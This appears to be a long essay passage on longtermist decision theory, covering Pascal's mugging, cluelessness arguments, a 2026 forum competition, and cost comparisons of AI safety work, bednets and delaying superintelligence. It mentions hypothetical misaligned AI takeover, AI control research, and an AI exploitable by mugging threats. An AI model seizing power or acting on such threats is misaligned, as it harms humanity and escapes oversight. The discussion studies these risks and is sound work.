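Fanaticism also has a negative form. Russell defines it as the claim that, for any loss and any small probability, there is a larger loss so bad that we should accept the smaller loss for certain to avoid that small chance of the larger one. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original 2007 version of the mugging, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. An AI that reasoned like Pascal would be an easy target for such threats.

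People who distrust tiny probabilities can't apply that distrust only to efforts to prevent extinction. A donor who ignores a one in ten billion chance of saving humanity should also ignore a one in ten billion chance of preventing astronomical suffering. If she ignores very improbable outcomes, rather than tiny chances of making a difference, she may have to ignore the worst suffering risks, along with the largest happy futures, which account for most of the expected value of survival.

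Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, because further years of misery don't seem to matter less and less. Someone who agreed with them about suffering, but thought the value of happiness had a limit, would be fanatical about suffering alone. They would have to give up even a wonderful future for everyone to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently vast misery.

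## Can anyone tell which way their actions push the far future?

A donor willing to act on a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe still has to assume that her gift makes the catastrophe less likely rather than more. If she can't tell which, the vast number of future lives at stake doesn't strengthen the case for giving, because those lives count as heavily against the gift as for it. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for having no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's.

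### Accidents that cancel out

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used the problem to argue against judging actions by their consequences. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates it with a story about Johann Kühberger, who directed the music at Passau cathedral. Kühberger told a priest that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Much smaller actions can also change history. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Since small changes in timing can affect who is born, even this short delay will probably lead somebody to conceive a different child. Everything that child does is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

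Greaves shows that an action's good and bad effects probably won't balance, even roughly. If an action has a million independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average. This distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So we can never be confident that helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

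Greaves argues that helping her can still have the higher expected value. Helping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. These possibilities therefore cancel out in our expectations, even though the actual effects don't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities that our evidence doesn't distinguish. Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. When someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the covers, the chance that the book is red is 50% if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 10% if we list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle needs limits, but finds it much less troublesome than Lenman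 does. In the old lady's case the two stories mirror each other exactly, and it would be very odd to give one of them a 90% probability while admitting that we had no reason to.

### Reasons on both sides

Some possible effects of our actions aren't balanced by equally likely opposite effects. Greaves calls it complex cluelessness when we have real reasons to expect good effects and real reasons to expect bad ones, but no way to weigh them against each other.

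Her best-known example, which Mogensen develops, is bednets. Saving children's lives may make the population larger, or smaller if parents who expect their children to survive decide to have fewer. Some studies find that lower birth rates fully offset the lives saved, others find only a partial offset, and their methods differ so much that the results are hard to combine. We would then need to know whether a larger population is good. More people probably means more inventions, but also more strain on the natural world, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Paying for bednets with foreign donations, instead of through local health services, may also have political effects.

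Nobody has a good reason to think the good and bad long-run effects of an action cancel out exactly. Even so, an honest person might be unable to say whether the overall effect is more likely to be good or bad.

### A range of probabilities

Some philosophers think the right response to such evidence is an imprecise credence, a degree of belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of one number.

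Suppose a health programme will save 100 lives now and also change the population in a way that eventually either saves a million lives or causes a million deaths. If p is the chance that the long-run effect is good, the expected number of lives saved is 100 + 1,000,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p).

| Chance that the long-run effect is good | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 40% | −199,900 |
| 49% | −19,900 |
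| 50% | 100 |
| 51% | 20,100 |
| 60% | 200,100 |

The programme is worth running only if p is above 49.995%. If our evidence only narrows p to between 40% and 60%, the programme is better than doing nothing at some values in that range and worse at others.

Mogensen considers the maximality rule for such cases, on which we should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every admissible probability. Under this rule, we should prefer neither option here. That doesn't mean they are equally good. If they were, saving one extra life now would make that option better, but saving 101 lives instead of 100 doesn't resolve the conflict.

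The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out an awkward consequence of the rule. Suppose someone is offered two bets on a claim whose probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second reverses these payoffs. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet alone has a positive expected value under some probabilities in that range and a negative one under others, so the rule permits declining both. Mogensen accepts that this counts against the rule, but he finds comparable faults in its rivals. One of them compares options only by their lowest expected values, which he thinks requires too much pessimism.

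### Bednets or Batkid

In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, arranged for a boy named Miles Scott to fight crime in San Francisco as "Batkid". The foundation's average wish cost about $7,500. According to GiveWell figures cited by Mogensen, the same money spent on bednets would do as much good as saving between two and ten young children. Most people who want their money to do the most good would find it easy to choose the bednets.

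Mogensen argues that a donor may have no impartial reason to prefer bednets to Make-A-Wish. By one of Bostrom's estimates, changing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point matters as much as 10^20 lives. Funding bednets instead of Make-A-Wish could easily raise or lower the risk by that much, so nearly all the difference in expected value between the two charities comes from effects we can't estimate. If a donor's credences are imprecise enough to include some probabilities that favour Make-A-Wish, and she follows the maximality rule, she has no impartial reason to prefer either charity.

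He doesn't claim to have proved this. There is no agreed method for deciding how wide a range of probabilities should be, so he appeals to the intuition that the range here is very wide. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he can't find a decision theory that gives the long term due weight, accounts for how little we know, and still supports those rankings.

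Mogensen doubts that funding work aimed directly at the far future avoids this uncertainty, because nobody has good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims. Greaves and MacAskill disagree. They don't think anyone could reasonably assign probabilities on which work on AI saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate how often such work could backfire. Unawareness means not having thought of some possible consequences, or understanding them only in rough outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which the AI fills space with paperclips and futures in which it leaves people 1% of the reachable universe. These futures could differ greatly in value, and we have no principled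 way to average their values.

In DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary from June, the argument has three premises.

Under the normative premise, an impartial altruist isn't justified in preferring one action to another just because it seems sensible. They must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.

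According to the conceptual premise, if our understanding of an action's consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect that our idealised selves would rank the action higher, lower or equal. DiGiovanni intends this to rule out informal best guesses as well as precise numbers.

The empirical premise is that our understanding of every pair of actions really is that coarse. If all three premises are true, nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to do one thing rather than another.

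The empirical premise is the boldest. DiGiovanni supports it partly by noting that people who try to improve the far future keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, for example, might realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help misaligned ones take power. She should presumably then worry more about dangers she hasn't noticed, but it's unclear how much more. The ideas that occur to her depend on what she reads, whom she talks to and what she enjoys thinking about. She might notice mostly the benefits of campaigning if she is eager to act, or mostly the dangers if she fears blame.

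### An example from AI safety

DiGiovanni applies the argument to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that one of four kinds of future will become permanent. The table gives his guesses about each future's value and how much control research would change its probability, in percentage points.

| Whose values become permanent | Change in probability | Value |
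|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent people | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent people | Whatever balances the other three | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Any other outcome | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The research could make a takeover more likely if it made AI companies complacent or helped them build more capable systems. It might also intensify a race that ended in a war with new weapons. And people might turn out to be less thoughtful or cooperative than the AIs that would have replaced them. If nobody from Earth settled space, aliens might, and their civilisation could be better or worse than ours.

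To get the net effect, we multiply each future's change in probability by its value and add the results. In one case, the research makes a future under misaligned AIs 2 percentage points less likely. It makes a future under benevolent people 1 point more likely, one under malevolent people 0.1 points more likely and other outcomes 0.9 points more likely. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the net effect is −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 + 0 = +0.0058. If a future under benevolent people is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the net effect is −0.0122.

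DiGiovanni gives three such pairs.

| What differs within the pair | Research helps | Research harms |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent people | 2: net +0.0058 | 0.2: net −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of a future under misaligned AIs | −0.5 points: net +0.0005 | +0.5 points: net −0.0045 |
| Where 0.2 points taken from misaligned AIs go | All to benevolent people: net +0.0010 | 0.04 to benevolent people, 0.16 to other outcomes: net −0.0003 |

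Averaging doesn't obviously help. The research comes out slightly good, at about +0.0019, if we take the midpoint of every range in the first table, but slightly bad, at about −0.0016, if we average the six cases in the second. The average of the six cases means little because DiGiovanni chose them to show that the sign can change. The midpoints probably don't mean much more, since the ranges are guesses.

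He says he made the numbers up. The example therefore shows what follows from ranges this wide, but not that a well-informed person's ranges have to be this wide. Someone confident that benevolent people would do better than misaligned AIs can reject the first reversal, and someone confident that control research makes a takeover less likely can reject the second. The third is harder to reject because it grants both claims. It requires only that most of the probability taken from misaligned AIs goes to other futures that are slightly worse than nothing.

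### A change of leadership

Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025 because of these arguments. For six years he had thought that reducing suffering risks was the most important thing in the world. Over about a year, he became convinced that nobody could tell whether work meant to reduce those risks raises or lowers the expected total of suffering, and he decided that he shouldn't lead an organisation that exists to do such work.

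The other members of the centre's conceptual research team, DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor interim research director. They replied that they took the arguments seriously. They said that people are probably unaware of many important considerations, and that the low probability of the worst outcomes makes it especially hard to be sure of helping. They remained convinced that the centre should continue its work, which now includes research on AI personas and bargaining, and planned to refine its strategy with these difficulties in mind. They didn't say where Clifton's reasoning went wrong, though one wouldn't expect a full rebuttal in a staffing announcement.

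Clifton stayed on part-time and began making grants for animal welfare at Polaris Ventures, a funder that didn't share his new view. He thought animal welfare work was more likely to be worthwhile than his previous work, but he wasn't confident that it avoided the same problem.

### The 2026 competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a contest for responses to DiGiovanni's argument, with $7,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 for a real solution or a decisive objection (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026, *Announcing*). Entrants could challenge a premise, challenge the inference, or accept the conclusion and explain what an altruist should do about it.

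The forum received 76 essays. In *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Aldred (2026) reports that the judges chose one winner and two joint runners-up, kept the $50,000, and had not significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is weak evidence that no good reply exists, because the judges were DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen. A commenter raised this problem in June. Aldred answered that he had tried to recruit other experts, and that Mogensen had no part in DiGiovanni's series.

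### Do unknown effects cancel?

The most popular reply is that we should treat unforeseen effects as zero if we don't know whether they will be good or bad. MacAskill says this about the effects our actions have on who is born. Greaves would agree in those cases, since they are cases of simple cluelessness.

DiGiovanni denies that the reply extends to considerations we haven't discovered. Not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that both directions are equally likely. If we believed that the unknown effects were exactly balanced, discovering one new danger would presumably change our view of the rest and upset the balance. Robi Rahman, another commenter, found this encouraging because if a discovery tells us how our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that discoveries point in several directions at once and that we don't know what the overall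 correction should be.

The reply is more likely to work for AI safety than for bednets. In the health programme, the 100 lives saved now are so few compared with a million later that p has to be almost exactly 50% or higher. The intended effect of AI safety work is itself an effect on the far future, so the unknown effects needn't cancel exactly, because they would have to be about as large as the intended effect to outweigh it. But the intended effect has to be good, and two of DiGiovanni's three reversals are about whether it is.

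### Is a weak guess better than none?

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, suggests keeping precise probabilities and paying attention to how easily they would change. We might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a candidate winning an obscure foreign election. An hour's reading wouldn't change the first probability but could raise the second to 80%. Lewis accepts that simply assigning a number to everything is too glib, and that precise probabilities wouldn't remove the feeling of a deeper problem.

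His proposal makes research very valuable. Suppose that p in the health programme is 50% now, and that a study is equally likely to move it to 40% or 60%. Without the study, the programme is worth 100 lives. With it, we would run the programme only if p moved to 60%, which would make the programme worth 200,100 lives. The chance of that is one half, so our prospects with the study are worth 100,050 lives.

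Lewis also argues that people forecast difficult political events better than chance, and that similar thinking should give us slightly useful guesses about which actions do more good. A slight advantage would be enough, since someone who was right 51% of the time about whether a choice would save or lose a million lives would save an expected 20,000 lives per decision.

DiGiovanni points out that we can't check judgments about total consequences the way we can check political forecasts. If the same habits that make a guess feel right also bias it, we could be correct 49% of the time and do as much harm as we hoped to do good. This objection seems weaker for whether a safety technique will make a company careless, which is fairly close to what forecasters already predict, than for whether a civilisation of people would be better than one of AIs over a billion years. A good record on the first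 question is little evidence that we can answer the second.

Richard Ngo, a researcher, objects that we can't list every possible consequence in ordinary life either, yet we aren't clueless there. DiGiovanni answers that our ignorance matters only when the decision depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill the gaps. He thinks this is seldom true when the goal is an everyday one, but always true when the goal is the total good of the universe.

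### Deferring to a better-informed self

Another objection is that refusing to compare options conflicts with principles about trusting better-informed judgment. DiGiovanni attributes this objection to the philosopher Caspar Hare and a 2025 paper by Tarsney and colleagues.

Suppose a donor can't compare a gift to a museum with a gift to a forest, and adding $1 to either wouldn't change that. A coin toss has put one gift in each of two sealed envelopes, and she may send one. The left envelope also contains an extra dollar. It seems better, because it offers the same chance of each gift plus a dollar. But she knows that if she opened both envelopes, she would have no preference between them, whichever gift was in which. So she must either give the extra dollar no weight or prefer an envelope that she knows she wouldn't prefer if she saw what was inside both.

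DiGiovanni replies that these principles can't justify choosing an action, because they give no information about which action has the better expected consequences. That seems right. Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that the donor ought to have some ranking of AI safety and bednets, not which she should rank first. Still, on his view she has to give up one of two very plausible ideas about the envelopes, which is a real weakness in his view.

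### Setting aside what we can't judge

Bracketing means basing a decision on the effects we can judge and leaving out the rest. In one version, we consider each person separately. A child who would otherwise die of malaria is clearly better off if we pay for bednets. We have no idea whether this would help or harm most people in the far future, so we leave them out and choose to pay for the bednets.

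One of the two joint runners-up defends this version by arguing that our reasons to help come from individual people, not from a total. If one person has a complaint against an action and nobody else clearly has a complaint either way, it is hard to see why we should override that person. A judge found this persuasive but doubted that it would settle real decisions. Bednets may be clearly good for some people in the far future and clearly bad for others, so we couldn't set those people aside and would still have to compare them. It is also unclear who counts as the same person in two futures that contain different people.

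A donor who brackets out the far future could still fund AI safety work for the sake of people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures implied a cost of $12,500 for each of those lives saved, and much less if the risk is higher. The donor would have to be confident that the work makes a deadly takeover less likely, which DiGiovanni questions in his second reversal, but she could ignore his doubts about aliens and the values of distant civilisations.

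### Ruling out some options

The winning essay accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they give us more guidance than DiGiovanni thinks. Suppose one project saves 100 lives if some claim is true, a second saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves 40 either way. The claim's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Neither of the first two saves more expected lives than the third at every probability in that range. But the third is never the best option, and tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves an expected 50 lives at every probability. We therefore have a reason not to choose the third, so DiGiovanni's conclusion that we never have such reasons is false.

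The essay recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one admissible probability. One judge admired the argument but thought this was very thin support. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one probability but terrible under another, which would favor resigning and campaigning for a pause.

The other runner-up is *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026), in which Vinding objects that the maximality rule is too abrupt. If 999 out of 1,000 admissible probabilities favour an action, the rule treats it as no better supported than if they were evenly split. Vinding argues that if we can tell plausible probabilities from implausible ones, we can probably also tell that some are more plausible than others. He suggests measuring how strongly we should prefer an action, for instance by dividing the gap between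 the midpoints of two ranges by half the sum of their widths. If one action's expected value lies between 0 and 100 and another's between −20 and 70, the gap is 25, half the sum of the widths is 95, and the first action is better to a degree of about 0.26.

This is a sensible improvement when we know roughly where the ranges end. A judge doubted that we ever know this in real cases, and if we are guessing the ends, we are also guessing the midpoints.

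### What each reply would have a donor do

A donor who thinks unknown effects cancel out can keep funding AI safety much as before. One who relies on best guesses can probably fund it too, but she has more work to do. DiGiovanni argues that she should take into account as many strange considerations as possible, instead of ignoring them, and look for the option that is best in light of them. Under Lewis's approach, she would first fund research that might change her mind. The argument from deference gives her no reason to pick one cause over another.

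Bracketing mostly favours near-term causes. Michael St Jules, commenting on the competition, suggested that one version of bracketing might favour people over farmed animals, because most farmed animals alive today will die before a new donation could help them. He later said that some of his reasoning was too quick.

Vinding recommends doing research and building up resources that people can use flexibly later. A forum contributor similarly asks, in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, why learning more shouldn't be better justified than doing nothing. DiGiovanni partly answers this in an appendix, where he argues that even if further study leads us to an action clearly better than doing nothing, that action might not be clearly better than what we would have done without the study. In that case, we have no impartial reason to prefer studying. He does think that much more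 evidence and better theories might one day let us compare some actions. But if advanced AI is about to determine the long-run future, a donor who waits for them may be too late to influence it.

DiGiovanni's argument applies only to impartial concern for total consequences, so someone who accepts all of it can still act on honesty, compassion or loyalty. But one judge noted that on almost any moral view, we should save two drowning children rather than one if nothing else is at stake. Anyone who relies on such a view has to explain why the number of children matters when the other consequences don't.

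## How far does the case for work on AI move when its inputs change?

A donor who believes AI safety work does more good than harm still needs to know how much good it does. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk.

The table varies the chance of catastrophe and the number of lives at stake but holds the 1% fixed. The first two results are Greaves and MacAskill's. The rest are new calculations using their method, not published estimates. For comparison, bednets save 0.025 lives per $100.

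| Lives at stake | Chance of AI catastrophe | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main estimate) | 0.1% | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times |
| 10^14 (restricted estimate) | 0.1% | 100 | 4,000 times |
| 10 billion a century, with a 1% chance that risk falls from 20% to 0.01% after this century | 0.1% | 1 | 42 times |
| 10 billion a century, with a 20% risk in every century | 0.1% | 0.05 | 2 times |
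| The 8 billion people alive today | 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.3 times |
| The 8 billion people alive today | 5% | 0.4 | 16 times |

The result depends most on the number of future lives. Counting only people alive today, instead of using the restricted estimate, divides the result by 12,500, while raising the AI risk from 0.1% to 5% multiplies it by only 50. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one gains only about 50 billion lives on average, instead of a hundred trillion.

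Counting only people alive today therefore removes nearly all of the estimated benefit of AI work. On these figures, AI work is still better than bednets if the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is above about 0.3%. That threshold is a little too low, because bednets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

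Most published estimates are well above 0.3%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents one of three questions about the danger from AI, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. Shulman and Thornley cite Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over a century in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. Ord's estimate combines a 50% chance of human-level AI with a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. At the high end, Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom.

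The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, from a survey in May and June. Experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

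These forecasts can't replace the 0.1%, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. But they give a minimum for expected deaths. A 2% chance of losing at least a tenth of the population means at least as many expected deaths as a 0.2% chance of losing everyone, and a 10% chance means at least as many as a 1% chance of losing everyone. If $1 billion removes 1% of this risk too, $100 saves at least 0.016 lives in the slow scenario and 0.08 in the fast one. The figure for bednets is between these two, so for a donor who counts only people alive today, the choice could depend on how fast AI improves.

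Death tolls also leave out the danger of a permanent dictatorship. Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This suggests that the 0.1% may also be too low for that part of the risk, although it isn't an estimate of lock-in, since most authoritarian governments don't last for ever.

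I wouldn't put much weight on any one of these numbers. AI researchers know how the systems work, but nobody has a record of forecasting the end of civilisation. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, machine-learning researchers' answers changed implausibly with minor changes in wording. Even so, a sceptic who counts only people alive today would need a risk estimate far below the usual answers, or a reason to doubt that money reduces the risk, to favour bednets.

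### What would another billion dollars achieve?

The second doubt is more serious. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% was a guess, and it is very hard to check. If no catastrophe happens, we won't know whether the money prevented one. Researchers can show that a technique makes a model behave better in tests, but to check the 1% they would also need to know how likely the failure it prevents would have been to cause a catastrophe, and whether somebody else would have fixed it.

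Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion spent on AI work would remove 1% of the risk. On the restricted estimate, AI work still matches bednets if that money removes only 0.00025%. If we count only people alive today and put the risk at 5%, it has to remove about 0.06%. With the risk at 0.1%, it has to remove about 3%, three times what they assumed. So their guess could be ten times too high without changing the longtermist's choice, but an error of that size would nearly eliminate the 16-to-1 advantage in the last row of the table.

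Growth in spending has a similar effect. Suppose spending starts at about $30 million a year, the main foundation's 2021 figure, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to annual spending, so that ten times the spending makes the next dollar a tenth as useful. The 16-to-1 advantage would then disappear at about $480 million a year, and the restricted estimate's 4,000-to-1 advantage at $120 billion a year. Returns could fall more slowly than this, since better tools and more capable models to study may make later research more productive.

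Funding can also vary widely within a field. The Center on Long-Term Risk needed only $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget, so money for preventing suffering risks may still be scarce even if other AI safety work has plenty. If Anthropic's IPO releases as much charitable money as MacAskill expects, donors will have even more reason to ask which projects would go unfunded without them. But a project isn't good just because it lacks funding. Some work is neglected because nobody has found a promising way to do it.

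### Could safety work make things worse?

Greaves and MacAskill's examples of organisations working on AI safety include teams inside Google DeepMind and OpenAI, companies that also build AI systems. A method that makes a model more reliable can make it safer, but it can also make it easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for a more powerful model.

Safety work can backfire even if it doesn't make AI more capable. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than is best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

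For example, suppose a reckless company will launch a superintelligence once the risk of catastrophe falls to 20%, and a cautious one will wait until it falls to 2%. The reckless company's system currently has a 40% risk, and the cautious company is on course to launch first. Someone then publishes a technique that halves the risk of any system. The reckless company launches at once, and humanity faces a 20% risk instead of 2%.

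One model in Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a milder case, in which a decision-maker who cares about people alive today can run safety tests before launching a superintelligence. In one scenario, the tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People alive today still do better on average because they get the benefits sooner, but the higher risk makes the tests harmful from the standpoint of someone who cares mainly about the long-run future.

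The chance that AI safety work does harm matters less if the original advantage was larger. Suppose the work either lowers the risk by the amount assumed or raises it by the same amount. A 40% chance that it raises the risk would remove four fifths of the expected benefit. The 16-to-1 advantage would fall to about 3 to 1, and bednets would be better once the chance of harm passed 47%. The 4,000-to-1 advantage would last until the chance of harm was within about 0.01 percentage points of 50%. Anyone who thinks that nobody can estimate this chance even roughly faces the problem of cluelessness again.

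### Does the case need the far future?

The case for government work on AI probably doesn't move when its inputs change. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter.

They consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, this is 1.85% a decade. Since five billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years. This is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

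Shulman and Thornley accept that the danger may not be spread evenly, since the worst of the AI and pandemic risk could be more than a decade away. But their conclusion doesn't need exact figures. Take Ord's 10% for AI, and suppose that $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk over the next decade. In expectation, this would save about 20,000 of the 340 million people in the United States. At the roughly $10 million that the US government will pay to prevent one death, the benefit is worth $200 billion, or 200 times the cost. With a risk of 0.1% a century, it is worth about $1.9 billion, still nearly twice the cost. (This example is not one of Shulman and Thornley's.)

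The donor's calculation was much closer because she compared AI work with bednets, which save a life for $4,000. The US government is willing to pay 2,500 times as much to save an American. So people can disagree about whether AI safety is the best use of a charitable donation and still agree that governments should pay for more of it.

Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument is too demanding to guide a democracy. If the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in existential risk, which most voters would never accept. They claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, and recommend that longtermists commit to the cost-benefit approach in politics. Longtermists could still try to persuade people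 to pay a little extra for projects that mostly benefit later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

A cost-benefit analysis that counts only present citizens makes a strong case for preventing disasters that would kill most people now alive, but a much weaker one for reducing suffering risks. For example, it gives almost no value to a project that would prevent the mistreatment of digital minds in the year 3000. Supporters of such a project have to appeal to the value of the far future, or at least to some concern for beings who don't exist yet.

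### Is it worth slowing down?

Whether we count future people makes an even greater difference to how fast AI development should go. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support 10^23 biological humans at a time. We would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second we delay settling it, or about 10^29 if computers can simulate human minds.

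Bostrom still put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so on the total view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

He noted an important exception even then. Someone with a person-affecting view might want technology to advance quickly so that people alive today live to enjoy it. They would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

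In a 2026 paper, Bostrom works out that balance for superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people alive today more years on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to those 40, the limit falls to about 33%.

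However, an average can hide a terrible outcome. Hardly anyone would accept a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, yet this calculation gives it the same score as a 96% chance that everyone dies.

Waiting is usually an option too. If the risk is 20% now and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait for people alive today at about eight months. The next table compares some other waits under the same assumptions.

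| Wait before launch | Chance that the launch succeeds | Average years left for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1,120 |
| 5 years | 88% | 1,094 |
| 20 years | 97.6% | 844 |
| 50 years | 99.9% | 429 |

In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, waiting 20 years reduces the average living person's life expectancy by 276 years. It also makes humanity's survival 17.6 percentage points more likely, which by the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* would justify a delay of more than 170 million years. The two papers are compatible because they consider different people's interests, and the later one leaves those of possible future generations for another time. In an online discussion of the later paper, one commenter suggests treating concern for existing people as one part of a more complex moral view.

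Even for existing people, eight months is probably too short a wait. The model gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that people have 40 years left on average. At that rate, 22% of them would die within ten years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population each year, and Shulman and Thornley expect 6.45% of Americans alive today to die of ordinary causes within a decade. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the right wait is likely to be several years.

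Bostrom also finds that caring less about later years lengthens the wait, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence usually shortens it. He suggests that safety research will speed up once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until advanced AI is possible, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI. He finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, although by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people because he is 58.

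Calls to slow down have since come from within the industry. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he agreed. The same month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. This doesn't show how large they think the risk is, because some may tolerate far more than others.

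On the total view, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. If only people alive today count and the risk is 20%, the delay has to lower the risk by about two percentage points using Bostrom's death rate, or about half a point using the actual death rate. Longtermists can therefore almost ignore the losses from waiting, but people who hold either view need to know whether a slowdown would reduce the risk at all.

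Bostrom lists many ways a pause might not help. Development could move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that progress is dangerously fast when it ends. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a system of control that is hard to remove, which should worry anyone who fears permanent dictatorship.

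Bostrom finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks present leads are only a few months. If American and Chinese projects are level, he suggests, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. The coordination Amodei proposes could allow a longer pause than any one company could sustain alone. Whether a pause should start now depends partly on how close AI is to the stage at which Bostrom expects safety research to speed up.
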